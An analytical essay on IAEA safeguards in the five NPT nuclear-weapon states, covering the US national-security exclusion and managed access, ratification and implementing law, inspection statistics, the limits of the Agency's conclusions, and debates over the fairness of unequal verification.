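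This last rule probably matters most in practice. It means the United States normally applies the exclusion while drawing up its declaration, before the Agency knows there is anything to exclude. Inspectors then never hear of the activity, so the United States does not have to refuse them access.

The rule may also go further than Article 1.b allows. Brooks assured the senators that the clause was not a "national inconvenience exemption", but his written statement said that if the Department of Energy could not provide access to an activity "for whatever reason", the department would not declare it. An activity that was merely dangerous or expensive to show would go undeclared, although Article 1.b gives no ground for omitting it. Brooks may have meant only security reasons, which he discussed in the previous sentence of his statement.

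### Refusing access and limiting it

An exclusion keeps inspectors out or keeps information from the Agency, whereas managed access lets inspectors in under restrictions. Every state with a full Additional Protocol can ask for managed access under Article 7, which is the same in the American protocol as in the model. It may do so "to prevent the dissemination of proliferation-sensitive information", such as a centrifuge design, to meet "safety or physical protection requirements", or to protect a firm's "proprietary or commercially sensitive information".

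Uribe and colleagues summarise the Article 7 grounds as safety and commercial secrecy, but the article also lets a country without nuclear weapons hide details that would help someone build a bomb. That ground is the closest to a military interest, but the country has no general right to hide things because they matter to its defence. If a Japanese laboratory had a secret radar project next to its fuel research, Japan could cover the radar only if one of the Article 7 grounds applied. The United States could cover a similar radar at one of its own laboratories under Article 1.c because of its significance for national security.

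The terms of managed access also differ between Article 1.c and Article 7. The state and the Agency make Article 7 arrangements jointly, and these must still allow credible assurance that nothing is hidden. Article 1.c gives the United States a right to use managed access without that condition. Brooks called this right "more robust" than the Article 7 version.

A subsidiary arrangement signed with the protocol lists measures that the United States may take under Article 1.c. Staff may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays. They may limit inspectors' use of instruments and environmental sampling to the purpose of the visit. In exceptional cases, they may admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of a building. The Senate attached an understanding that the list is illustrative, so American officials may use other measures.

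Managed access is more useful to the Agency than the exclusion, since inspectors may still be able to answer their question. American officials told the committee that they would choose managed access only where they were confident it would protect the secret, and would otherwise use the exclusion. The Defense Department expected to rely on managed access only where the Department of Energy had declared a site at which Defense also had something to protect.

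### From signature to entry into force

Non-nuclear-weapon states had pressed the United States to accept the new measures itself, and it promised to do so, but with a national-security exclusion. The IAEA's Board approved the American protocol on 11 June 1998, and the two sides signed it the next day. President George W. Bush sent it to the Senate in May 2002, shortly after Brill's letter. On 4 March 2004 the Foreign Relations Committee voted 19 to 0 for a resolution of ratification with two conditions and eight understandings. These governed relations between the Senate and the president, and the United States did not have to send them to the Agency.

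Both conditions concerned security. The president had to certify that regulations on the exclusion would be in force within 180 days of ratification and would follow principles the government had already developed, which the committee had seen in a classified study. The same deadline applied to guidance on managed access and to counter-intelligence training at sensitive locations that the government meant to declare. The president also had to certify that officials would finish their vulnerability assessments, which examine what an inspector could learn at a given place. The Defense and Energy departments had carried out ten in 1999 and 2000, but the assumptions behind them were no longer valid.

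The understandings made Brill's letter the standard for carrying out the protocol. They also gave Congress 60 days to pass a joint resolution, on national-security grounds, blocking a location that the president wants to add to certain parts of the declaration. If the president removes a location for security reasons, Congress gets an explanation but has no comparable procedure for keeping the location open. Another understanding, on companies' confidential information, closely follows a condition the Senate had attached to the chemical weapons treaty.

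The committee printed a cost estimate by the Congressional Budget Office. The office expected American agencies to spend 20 to 30 million dollars on preparations and 10 to 15 million a year after that, mostly to protect national security and companies' secrets. It assumed that inspectors would visit about twelve additional sites a year, which would cost the Agency about 240,000 dollars. On these estimates, annual American spending would be at least forty times what the Agency spent on the visits.

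After the Senate approved the protocol, Congress still had to pass legislation before it could enter into force, because some provisions, such as those requiring companies to report their activities and admit inspectors, needed a basis in law. Congress passed the act in December 2006. The government also wanted the Agency to accept that every visit must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Uribe and colleagues suggest that preparing laboratories for inspectors may also have prolonged the process.

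### Who decides inside the American government

The Defense Department applies the exclusion to all its facilities. Mark Esper, testifying for the department in 2004, said that as a general rule the United States would not declare any site that the department owned or operated, then or in the past. The policy also extends to privately owned sites. According to Uribe and colleagues, it can cover defence-funded research and contractors' plants that do work critical to American military superiority.

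Contractors can therefore receive conflicting instructions. A company that makes reactor components may have to report them under the protocol while also doing secret work for the military. A Defense Department procurement rule, DFARS's *National security exclusion*, covers this case. When a contractor tells its programme manager that it has something to report, the manager either carries out a security assessment of whether and how inspectors could have access, or sends the responsible treaty office a written justification for excluding the location. This justification stays within the department, since the United States does not have to give the Agency reasons for an exclusion. Managers must consider former activities as well as current ones.

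Other departments make similar decisions about their own secrets. Esper told the committee that any agency with a security interest in a place could invoke the exclusion or managed access, before or during an inspection, even if another agency was leading the visit. A location is therefore open to inspectors only if no department with secrets there objects.

Article 1.b permits the United States to withhold protected locations, and the 2006 act makes this compulsory under domestic law. The act, which was still in the U.S. Code under *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* in July 2026, bars the government from declaring any current or former Defense Department or Energy Department location of direct national-security significance, or letting the IAEA inspect it under the protocol. It also bars the government from giving the IAEA classified information. Congress would have to change the law before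 a president could show inspectors such a location under the protocol.

Congress was especially strict about environmental sampling, which can pick up particles that staff do not know are there and so cannot hide as they could a machine. Under the protocol, inspectors may ask to take samples at a location they specify, unless the United States excludes it. The act instead forbids all such sampling unless the president determines, and reports to Congress, that it meets certain conditions. The samples must not give the Agency access to anything of direct national-security significance. The United States must have had time for consultations, unless it requested the sampling. The sampling must also be "necessary to increase the capability of the IAEA" to detect undeclared nuclear activities in a non-nuclear-weapon state. The same conditions apply to wide-area sampling, which looks for traces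 across a whole region and would also need the approval of the Agency's Board.

The requirement that sampling help detection abroad is unrelated to security. If the Agency wanted to wipe surfaces in a university laboratory that had never done military work, the samples would reveal no secrets, but the president would still have to refuse them if they would not help inspectors elsewhere. Under the act, neither setting "a good example of cooperation" nor building political support for sampling in other countries makes sampling necessary. This is odd, because setting an example was a main reason for having an American protocol. *Findings*, the act's opening section in the U.S. Code, states that the United States joined to open its civil nuclear activities to the "same IAEA inspections" as other countries. It has not done so for sampling, since Japan, for example, could not refuse a sample on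 the ground that it would not help detection in another country.

Nationals of countries that the State Department has designated as supporters of terrorism may not enter the United States to carry out inspections under the protocol or a related safeguards agreement. American officials must accompany inspectors throughout visits under the protocol. At least every five years, the president must have vulnerability and counter-intelligence assessments made of the places open to inspection.

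The president must also send Congress a list of the places and activities concerned, with reasons for adding or removing each, at least 60 days before submitting the first declaration or any revision of it. The president must certify that every agency with a security interest in a listed place has examined it. These reports do not cover activities that the departments left out from the start, so Congress does not get a full account of the exclusions.

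### A shared building at a national laboratory

Suppose a Department of Energy national laboratory has a two-storey building. On the ground floor, scientists test metal tubes for reactor fuel without using nuclear material, and the government pays for the work. Upstairs, other scientists study warhead components. The ground-floor work is fuel-cycle research, so the United States must declare it unless the exclusion applies.

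The department must decide whether it could safely let inspectors see the tube tests, so it sends a team to assess the building. The Budget Office estimates that this takes about ten engineers one week and costs about $220,000. If the team finds that visitors could learn about the warhead work from the noise, the staff or the equipment in the corridor, the department leaves the tube research out, and the Agency gets no notice. The Agency could still ask to take environmental samples at the laboratory, but Brill's letter ruled that out in advance for any current or former weapons production site.

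If the team is instead satisfied, the department declares the tube research with a general description of the work and its location, but does not mention the upper floor. The declaration goes to the Agency after the report to Congress.

The Agency's right to visit depends partly on how the building is classified. The NRC's *Additional Protocol* explains that a "site" is a facility that has sent the Agency design information under the voluntary offer agreement, and everything else is a "location". On a site, the Agency may ask for access selectively, to assure itself that nothing is undeclared. The laboratory building is a location, so the Agency may ask for access only if it has a question about the declaration or finds an inconsistency in it. Suppose an inspector in Vienna reads a scientific article by the tube researchers and notices a furnace that does not fit the declared work. The Agency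 asks for an explanation, and the United States replies in writing. If the reply does not settle the matter, the Agency may request access with the usual day's notice, giving its reasons and the activities it wants to carry out.

Officials from the Department of Energy escort two inspectors to the ground floor. Staff have put away the tube manufacturer's test results under Article 7 because the results are commercially sensitive. Under Article 1.c, they have locked the door to the stairs, logged off the shared computers and covered a crate waiting to go up to the warhead team. The inspectors look at the furnace, ask what it does and see that it is for heating metal tubes. They have answered the Agency's question without learning anything about warheads.

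One inspector then asks to wipe the bench beside the furnace. The protocol would ordinarily allow this, but the escorts refuse because the wipe might pick up particles that people have tracked in from upstairs. The exclusion applies only to this technique, and the rest of the visit can continue. Even if the bench were clean, no one could take a sample until the president had made a determination and reported it to Congress, which could hardly happen within a day.

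The visit could also fail altogether. On the morning of the inspection, an official from the Defense Department, which has an interest in the warhead work, might decide that a locked door was not enough. The department could then invoke the exclusion for the whole building without the United States having to explain why to the Agency. It is unclear whether the United States would still have to make "every reasonable effort" to answer the question by other means, because Article 1.b removes the instance from the protocol. It would have good reason to offer photographs or documents anyway, since the Agency would otherwise have no explanation for the furnace and no access to the building.

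### The other four protocols

Britain, France, Russia and China limited their protocols mainly by declaring less. Their declarations mostly cover exports to non-nuclear-weapon states and work done for or with those states. The table is based on Uribe and colleagues and on the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024), which reflects the later British revision.

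| State | In force | Security exception | What the state declares | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2009 | "Direct national security significance" | Everything in the model, including purely domestic civil work | Yes, subject to the exclusion |
| United Kingdom | 2004, revised protocol 2020 | None | Activities linked to non-nuclear-weapon states | Yes, within that scope |
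| France | 2004 | None | Activities linked to non-nuclear-weapon states | Yes, within that scope |
| Russia | 2007 | "Security or the national interest" | Activities linked to non-nuclear-weapon states | None |
| China | 2002 | None | Activities linked to non-nuclear-weapon states | None |

(Uribe and colleagues give two dates for Russia, February 2000 and October 2007. The earlier one cannot be right. Russia signed its protocol only on 22 March 2000, and President Putin signed the law ratifying it in October 2007, according to RIA Novosti's *Putin signs law on ratification of additional protocol with IAEA* (2007).)

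The states within each pair also differ in smaller ways. France dropped wide-area environmental sampling, while the United Kingdom allowed it if it would help the Agency detect secret activities in a non-nuclear-weapon state. Russia does not supply the ten-year plan for its fuel cycle that the model requires. China omitted the entries on government-funded fuel-cycle research and on the buildings at nuclear sites. It also omitted the article under which the Agency reports back to the state on its activities and conclusions.

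Russia has the widest exception, because "national interest" could cover embarrassing contracts and valuable customers as well as military secrets. But Russia needs an exception less than the United States does, because it removed all the articles on complementary access from its protocol. It can therefore use the exception only to withhold information, mostly about dealings with countries that may have to report the same dealings themselves.

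Uribe and colleagues consider much of the Russian and Chinese information repetitive for this reason. They conclude that the two countries' statement of cooperation benefits non-proliferation more than the information does. But the repetition may be more useful than they suggest. If Russia reports sending enrichment equipment to a country that reports no such import, the Agency can detect a discrepancy that neither declaration would reveal alone.

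### A broad protocol with an exclusion, or a narrow one without

On paper, the American protocol gives inspectors more access than any of the other four. The United States must declare a factory that makes centrifuge parts solely for its domestic civil industry, and the Agency may ask to visit it to resolve a question. The British and French protocols do not cover a factory with no connection to a non-nuclear-weapon state, and the Russian and Chinese protocols give inspectors no right to enter any factory. Before ratification, the State Department estimated that the United States might have to declare about 1,775 places, although some 1,000 of them were abandoned uranium mines that inspectors would probably never visit.

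If the factory also works with a German partner and has a secret military contract, the United States could exclude it without explanation. The United Kingdom would have to declare the German work and could not cite a security exclusion to keep inspectors away from it, although it could restrict what they saw. The British and French protocols may therefore give inspectors a firmer right than the American one to examine links with non-nuclear-weapon states, which are the most useful links to an Agency looking for secret weapons programmes.

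How much more the American protocol yields in practice depends on how often the United States uses the exclusion. The Agency cannot count exclusions that officials make before they submit a declaration. Brooks told the Senate that the United States was the only nuclear-weapon state to have accepted the entire model, which is true of the text apart from Article 1. Uribe and colleagues praise the American protocol as the fullest of the five but acknowledge that the United States could in theory use the exclusion to pick a few isolated, easily visited programmes, or to block complementary access completely.

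They also see an advantage in having the full text in place. The United States can widen its declarations later without negotiating a new protocol, whereas Russia would have to accept complementary access by treaty before inspectors could use it. This is a real benefit for civil laboratories and factories, but not for military sites of direct national-security significance, which the 2006 act forbids the government to declare.

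## What inspectors see and what they can conclude

The Agency uses only a small part of the access that the five states have offered. In 2024 it applied safeguards at ten facilities in those states, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026), which draws on the Agency's annual report. That is less than 1 per cent of the more than 1,300 facilities and other locations where inspectors worked that year.

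### Ten facilities

Three of the ten are enrichment plants, in China, France and the United Kingdom. Four are storage facilities, two in the United Kingdom, one in Russia and one in the United States. The others are a reprocessing plant and a fuel factory in France, and a power reactor in China. The selection changes slowly. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024) gives the same numbers and types for 2022.

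The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it makes in these states, but its *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), a restricted report to the Board that later appeared online, gives the figures for that year.

| State | Eligible facilities, 2019 | Selected | Inspections | Person-days of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 26 | 3 | 8 | 67 |
| France | 17 | 3 | 23 | 110 |
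| Russia | 23 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 61 | 3 | 43 | 200 |
| United States | 273 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 400 | 11 | 79 | 392 |

A person-day is one inspector's presence at a facility on one day. Inspectors spent 11 person-days in the United States and four in Russia. They spent 288 of the 392 person-days at three enrichment plants, probably because such plants run continuously and their operators could adapt them to make weapons-grade uranium. In the same year, inspectors spent 1,103 person-days on 432 inspections in Iran, which had 21 facilities under safeguards.

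The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace collects some newer figures released by France and Britain. In 2024 France had 17 facilities open to inspection, divided into 38 material balance areas. The Agency selected three of the facilities: the reprocessing plant at La Hague, the Georges Besse enrichment plant and the mixed plutonium-uranium fuel factory at Marcoule. Inspectors came ten times and spent 61 person-days, roughly half the 2019 effort. The British regulator counted 37 IAEA inspections in 2024, while the Agency counted 43 for 2019. Some of the difference may be due to how each body counts. Worldwide, the Agency's effort has stayed fairly level, with nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

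Counting facilities understates the coverage, because a few hold a great deal of material. At the end of 2019 the five states had 10,941 significant quantities of unirradiated plutonium under safeguards, or about 87 tonnes. Their safeguarded material of all kinds, measured in significant quantities, came to nearly four times the total in the roughly 110 states outside the Agency's best-verified group. Yet inspectors spent less than a fifth as many person-days on it, partly because stored plutonium needs little attention once they have measured and sealed it.

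The Agency also learns about facilities it never visits from the accounts that states send it. In 2019, the United Kingdom, which reports on every facility it has offered, supplied more than two-thirds of the inventory-change reporting the Agency received from the five nuclear-weapon states, while Russia supplied none. Without inspections, the Agency can check such accounts only against each other and against trading partners' records.

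### How the Agency chooses

According to the 2019 report, the Agency considers several factors when it picks a facility from an eligible list. The selection may satisfy a legal obligation under another agreement, as with the American research reactor chosen in 1981. It may give inspectors experience with a new technique or instrument. It may save money in countries that import nuclear material. If a French plant enriches uranium for a Japanese reactor, inspectors can measure the uranium and seal its container in France, so inspectors in Japan have less to do when it arrives.

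Two of these factors concern the quality or cost of inspections in general, and the third concerns promises the state has made elsewhere. The Agency does not list suspicion of the host state as a factor.

The type of plant also matters. In countries with comprehensive agreements, the Agency identifies "acquisition paths", the sequences of steps by which a state could obtain material for a bomb, and estimates how long each would take. It assigns the most inspection to short paths and to those that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing, as the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains. The selections in the nuclear-weapon states show similar priorities, since eight of the ten facilities enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or store nuclear material.

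The method is harder to apply to the five nuclear-weapon states because the Agency calls a path "near term" if a state could complete it within two years, and these states completed theirs decades ago. Hiroshima for Peace reports that the Agency has developed plans of this general kind for France and the United Kingdom. As of August 2025, the Agency had not yet assessed whether the current version of the method would work for states with voluntary offers.

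The Agency selects so few facilities mainly because inspectors have less to detect in a nuclear-weapon state. If they skip an American fuel factory, the most they are likely to miss is a transfer that the United States could have made lawfully by giving notice. The Agency has to keep its inspections within its existing resources, so inspections in the United States take time away from countries where a loss would matter more.

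This is a sensible use of inspectors, but it has weakened the commercial demonstration that the American agreement was written to provide. In the 1980s the Agency rotated its inspections among American reactors and fuel factories, but in 2024 the only safeguarded American site was a storage facility. The French and British plants are now better examples, because companies sell enrichment and reprocessing services abroad.

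### Visits under the Additional Protocols

Complementary access has been rare in the nuclear-weapon states. The United States was the first of the five to host a complementary access visit, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace. In 2019 the Agency made 33 such visits in Iran alone but none in the nuclear-weapon states, although those states sent it 77 declarations under their protocols, including 26 from the United States. Before the United States ratified its protocol, the Congressional Budget Office assumed that inspectors would visit about twelve additional American sites a year.

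The 2019 figure of zero counts only visits that took place, so it does not show whether the United States refused any. The Agency uses the protocols in these states to look for information that could strengthen its conclusions about non-nuclear-weapon states, and it may have had no question that a visit to the United States would answer. The figure would also be zero if the United States had turned down a request, or if officials had used the exclusion to keep the activities of interest to inspectors out of the declaration.

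### The yearly conclusion

In its annual Safeguards Statement, the IAEA draws a single conclusion for all five nuclear-weapon states. For 2024, it concluded that the safeguarded nuclear material in "selected facilities" was still in peaceful use or had left safeguards "as provided for in the agreements".

The words "selected facilities" limit the conclusion to ten sites. It does not cover the hundreds of other facilities on the eligible lists, or anything the five states never listed. The word "or" weakens it further, because the conclusion would be true even if the states had notified the Agency, withdrawn all the material and put it into warheads. "As provided for in the agreements" refers to the withdrawal procedure, which for the United States requires notice but not a peaceful purpose.

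The Agency sometimes reports which nuclear-weapon states made no withdrawals from selected facilities. For 2019, it listed all of them except China. For 2022, as quoted by Hiroshima for Global Peace, it listed only France, Russia and the United Kingdom, which suggests that both China and the United States withdrew something from a selected facility that year. Outside readers cannot tell from this how much they withdrew or why, and the British record shows that many withdrawals have ordinary explanations.

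The Agency has also changed how it describes the finding behind the conclusion. For 2019 it reported "no indication of the diversion" of safeguarded material in the five states, and for 2024 it reported no indication of "undeclared withdrawal from safeguards". The newer wording is more accurate, because a voluntary offer agreement forbids improper withdrawal, whereas a comprehensive agreement forbids diversion. In both versions, "no indication" means that inspectors found no evidence of a breach, but they could have missed one.

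The Agency can draw a much stronger conclusion about a non-nuclear-weapon state, known as the broader conclusion, that *all* its nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It considers this only for a state with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. It must find no sign that the state has diverted declared material, and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. To check for undeclared material or activities, staff compare the state's whole declared programme with inspection results, satellite images and other information. They make complementary access visits where necessary and must resolve every anomaly and inconsistency. Once the Agency has drawn the broader conclusion, it can inspect the state's declared facilities less intensively.

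The Agency's conclusions for 2024 therefore differ a good deal in what they rule out.

| States | What the conclusion covers | Could it be true if the state were making nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| 75 with the broader conclusion | All nuclear material | No |
| 92 others with comprehensive agreements | Declared nuclear material | Yes, from undeclared material |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | Material, facilities and other items under safeguards | Yes, from other material |
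| The five nuclear-weapon states | Material in selected facilities, unless properly withdrawn | Yes, from other material or from material withdrawn with notice |

The Agency can conclude that a state's declared material remained in peaceful activities even when it suspects the state of hiding a reactor, because the conclusion does not cover undeclared material. It did so for Syria in 2019, when it still thought it very likely that a building destroyed at Dair Alzour had been a reactor that Syria should have declared.

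The Agency can also decline to draw a conclusion. For 2025 it could draw none about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities, as the European Union noted "with grave concern" in a statement to the Board. For 2024 it drew none for 15 states, most of which had little or no nuclear material, because their agreements contained an old protocol that suspends most reporting and inspection. It did draw one for the United States, which has thousands of warheads, because it had to account only for the material in one American store.

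### Sampling from a list the state has written

Elementary probability shows what inspectors can learn from the inspected state's own list. Suppose the state lists *L* facilities, inspectors visit *n* of them, chosen at random, and the state is breaking its promise at exactly one site. The inspectors' only information is what they find on their visits.

Probability of finding a breach at a listed site ≤ *n*/*L*

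Probability of finding a breach at an unlisted site = 0

The first figure is an upper bound because inspectors may visit the right site and still miss the breach. The second figure does not depend on *n*.

Suppose a state has 100 listed facilities and 20 unlisted ones. If inspectors visit 10 of the listed facilities, they have at most a 10 per cent chance of finding a breach at one of the 100. If they draw a fresh sample of 10 every year and the breach continues, the maximum chance rises to about 65 per cent after ten years. If they visit all 100, it rises to 100 per cent. In every case, the chance of detecting a breach at the 20 unlisted facilities is zero.

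Because the state wrote the list, it would put any deliberate breach at a site it had left off, and inspectors who visited all 100 listed facilities would have no chance of finding it. Treating the breach as equally likely to be at any of the 120 facilities would wrongly put that chance at up to 83 per cent. An observer who began by giving even odds that such a state was cheating should still give even odds after 100 clean inspections, because an honest state would have produced the same results.

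Selecting 11 facilities out of 400 at random would give a ceiling of about 3 per cent, and selecting one out of 273 would give a ceiling of 0.4 per cent. The actual selection is less favourable to inspectors because the Agency chooses facilities for practical reasons and often keeps the same ones for years, and the state knows which ones they are. A state that wanted to avoid inspectors could use a listed facility that the Agency had not selected.

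Inspectors can sometimes learn about one site from another. A secret enrichment plant needs uranium, and if a non-nuclear-weapon state takes it from a declared factory, the factory's books should no longer balance. The Agency also looks for undeclared plants directly, and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to Xinhua. These methods give it some chance of finding an unlisted plant in a country such as Japan, where the plant would be evidence of a violation. They are much less useful in the United States. With proper notice, the United States can move material from a declared factory to an unlisted site, and the factory's books will still balance. A satellite image of a military plant there would show that the plant exists, but not that the United States had violated its agreement.

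The voluntary offers mainly forbid the five states from removing safeguarded material without following the agreed procedure. A state can do that only where safeguards apply, so any breach will be at a facility that inspectors visit. The agreements' limits therefore matter little, and the Agency does not need to see an American warhead plant to check this promise. The NPT does not forbid such a plant, and the voluntary offers would be almost worthless if they were meant to stop the five states from making weapons.

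Some promises by nuclear-weapon states extend beyond the selected facilities, and inspecting those facilities is not enough to verify them. If the United States or the United Kingdom wrongly left a civil facility off its list, inspectors could not discover this by visiting the listed ones. The British government states that all enrichment and reprocessing in the country has taken place under safeguards since 1998. Inspectors can confirm this for the plants they know about, but they would need another way to establish that there are no others.

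Inspecting only listed facilities cannot verify a ban on an activity that a state could continue at unlisted ones. Inspectors who visited Iraq's declared facilities missed a weapons programme that was partly in undeclared buildings close by. The same could happen if the five nuclear-weapon states agreed to stop making plutonium for weapons but kept their present right to decide which facilities to list. A state that wanted to continue could leave one reprocessing plant off its list. Inspectors could then visit every listed facility every day and truthfully report that they had found no breach.

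## Is inspection limited by the inspected state fair and legitimate?

Governments without nuclear weapons have objected to the safeguards arrangements since the NPT negotiations, but their reasons have changed. In 1967 Japan and West Germany feared commercial disadvantage. Most objections now come from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, which objects on principle.

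### Four complaints

Critics often call the arrangements discriminatory, which can mean several different things.

| Complaint | What critics object to | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal obligations | Five states may have nuclear weapons and the others may not | Nuclear disarmament |
| Unequal burdens | Japan must put all its civil plants under safeguards, but most American plants never see an inspector | Treating both countries' plants alike, or compensating Japan |
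| Self-judging exclusion | The United States decides for itself what its national-security exclusion covers | An outside judge |
| No end date | The five states can keep their special position indefinitely | A deadline for disarmament |

A reform could answer one complaint without answering the others. If the United States opened every civil reactor and fuel factory to inspection, its companies would carry the same burden as Japanese ones, but it would still have thousands of warheads. If foreign judges reviewed its security exclusions, the Agency would still inspect very few of the facilities on the American list. The United States could make either change through a new agreement with the Agency. The unequal obligations and the missing end date are part of the NPT itself, so no safeguards agreement could remove them.

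### Fairness and legitimacy

Fairness is about how an arrangement divides burdens and benefits. A rule or institution has normative legitimacy if those subject to it have good reason to accept it, and sociological legitimacy if they do accept it. A government can think a rule unfair and still have good reason to accept it. Japan, for example, accepted a heavier burden than the United States, but in return South Korea and many other countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and let inspectors check.

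In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed standards for judging international institutions. An institution should respect basic human rights, provide benefits that the feasible alternatives would not, and follow its own procedures and stated goals. Buchanan and Keohane gave limited weight to the consent of weak states, which may not be in a position to refuse. The safeguards system as a whole does fairly well by these standards, since a world without inspections would probably be more dangerous for the states that complain about them. American law is less consistent with its stated goals, since the act in which Congress accepted the "same IAEA inspections" as other countries also forbids most environmental sampling.

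Thomas Franck, an international lawyer, argued in *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990) that states are more inclined to obey a rule if its meaning is clear and if it treats like cases alike. On his account, states may still obey a vague rule if a body they trust interprets it. The phrase "direct national security significance" is vague, and the government that benefits from it decides what it means.

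Sociological legitimacy is harder to judge. Comprehensive safeguards agreements are in force in 182 states, which suggests wide acceptance, but a government may comply only to avoid losing trade or facing sanctions. The political scientists Nina Tannenwald and Harald Müller both treat disputes about justice as a real source of conflict within the NPT.

### The Non-Aligned argument

In April 2025, the movement's NPT members called on the nuclear-weapon states to "undertake to accept full-scope safeguards", another name for comprehensive ones, solely to verify those states' own obligations under the NPT. The call appears in the Non-Aligned Movement's *Safeguards* (2025), a working paper for the 2026 Review Conference, one of a series that the parties hold roughly every five years. Indonesia repeated the call at the conference on 4 May 2026, in the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation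 of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026).

With the unstated steps supplied, the argument runs as follows.

1. In the NPT, the nuclear-weapon states promised not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, and to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith.
2. Inspectors check the promises of the non-nuclear-weapon states but not these.
3. When the parties to a treaty rely on one another's promises, it is unfair to check only some of them without a good reason.
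4. The nuclear-weapon states have no reason good enough to last indefinitely.
5. They should therefore accept full-scope safeguards.

Defenders of the present system mostly dispute premise 4. But the conclusion also has a problem, because full-scope safeguards cover nuclear material in peaceful use and so would be a poor check on the promises in premise 1. If the United States gave an ally 10 kilograms of plutonium from its weapons stockpile, it would break Article I, but its civil accounts would still balance. Inspectors might detect the transfer only if the plutonium came from a civil store, and they could never detect a gift of warhead designs from material accounts.

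The Non-Aligned states also want the inspections to provide "baseline data" for disarmament, and this is more promising. If the United States dismantled its arsenal, inspectors would need to verify that it had not kept material back. This would be easier if they had already measured its civil stocks and could see what moved between civil and military sites. The group also wants to prevent civil material from going into weapons. The NPT does not forbid the five nuclear-weapon states from using civil material this way, so the group is asking for a new commitment as well as a check on existing ones. It could reply that a government that puts civil plutonium into new warheads is hardly negotiating in good faith to end the arms race.

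Other governments have made narrower versions of the argument. At a preparatory meeting in August 2024, Iran objected to a draft that allowed "the scope of transparency to be decided by the nuclear-weapon States alone", according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2024). Iran was applying the complaint about self-judging to what the five nuclear-weapon states disclose about their arsenals.

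Brazil uses the inequality mainly as a reason not to accept more inspection itself. In a report to the 2015 conference (United Nations, 2015), it argued that any new verification duties must be weighed against the nuclear-weapon states' record on disarmament. Brazil (2026) told this year's conference that Additional Protocols are voluntary and that non-proliferation duties can last only if there is a genuine commitment to disarm. It asked for "non-selectivity" but did not ask for more inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states. If Brazil's position prevailed, the two classes of state would be somewhat more equal, but inspectors would know less about the non-nuclear-weapon states and no more about the United States.

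### Action 30

The nuclear-weapon states have already agreed that inspectors should see more of their civil facilities. The 2010 Review Conference, the last to agree on an outcome, called for wider safeguards on peaceful facilities in the five states (United Nations, *Final Document*, 2010, Action 30). The safeguards would fall under the existing voluntary offers and be applied in the most economic and practical way possible, taking the Agency's resources into account.

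Action 30 is much weaker than the Non-Aligned demand because it sets no target and still lets each state choose what to offer. It has also had little visible effect, since the Agency was inspecting only ten facilities in the five states in 2024. But the five joined the consensus, so they can no longer object in principle to wider inspection.

The second half of Action 30 is less helpful to the critics. It says comprehensive safeguards and Additional Protocols should apply universally once nuclear weapons have been eliminated. A nuclear-weapon state can therefore reply that the Non-Aligned states agreed in 2010 to postpone equal treatment until after disarmament. Egypt has used the same passage for the opposite purpose. At the 2024 meeting, it wanted the chair's draft to repeat the 2010 language so that the text would not present the Additional Protocol as something every state should already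 have. Brazil argued at the same meeting that the 2010 plan and the resolutions of the Agency's annual conference were the only acceptable basis for text on safeguards agreements and protocols.

Governments had also been divided over the protocol in 2010. According to *Verification implications of the 2010 NPT review* (2018), many Western countries argued that without it the Agency could not conclude that all of a state's nuclear material was in peaceful use, but opinion was split on whether to make it compulsory. *The NPT Action Plan Monitoring Report* (Acheson, 2015) found definite progress by March 2015 on 12 of the plan's 23 non-proliferation actions but on only 5 of its 22 disarmament actions.

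### A promise the five did not make

The main defence of the present system is that inspection exists to verify the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, which the five nuclear-weapon states never made. In 1996, Spain made a version of this argument to the committee negotiating the Model Additional Protocol. It said that secret nuclear material and activities could, by definition, be found only in countries with comprehensive agreements, because only those had promised to declare everything.

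This is a good answer to the charge that the Agency treats like cases differently. But it explains the unequal inspections by unequal obligations, which also need to be justified. The usual justification is that in 1968 the five would not have signed a treaty that required them to disarm at once, and a treaty without the two superpowers would have given little protection to anyone. The other countries accepted the inequality partly because Article VI committed the five to negotiate an end to it.

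If that is the justification, it depends on the inequality being temporary. The NPT originally had a 25-year term, which the parties extended indefinitely in 1995. Many non-nuclear-weapon states insist that the extension did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. The first draft of the 2026 conference's outcome document affirmed this, but a later version dropped it, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). In *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, quotes the American delegation's closing remark at the conference: "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty". He considers the remark a reversal of the treaty's design. It also weakens the defence of unequal inspection, because a government that treats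 disarmament as peripheral cannot easily tell Brazil that the inequality is temporary.

The complaint about the missing end date therefore seems the best founded of the four, but full-scope safeguards would not resolve it. *Permanent* verification of material the five no longer need for defence, another request in the Non-Aligned paper, would come closer. If the United States gave up its right to withdraw plutonium that came from dismantled warheads, inspectors would be verifying a step towards disarmament that the country could not lawfully reverse.

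### A judge in its own case

Few governments deny that nuclear-weapon states may keep some secrets from inspectors. Even the non-nuclear-weapon states have an interest in this secrecy, because an inspector who learned how to build a warhead could take the knowledge home. In March 2026 the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve countries including Japan, Germany, Mexico and Nigeria, asked the five nuclear-weapon states for figures on their warheads and weapons material, but "without prejudice to national security" (*Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference*, 2026).

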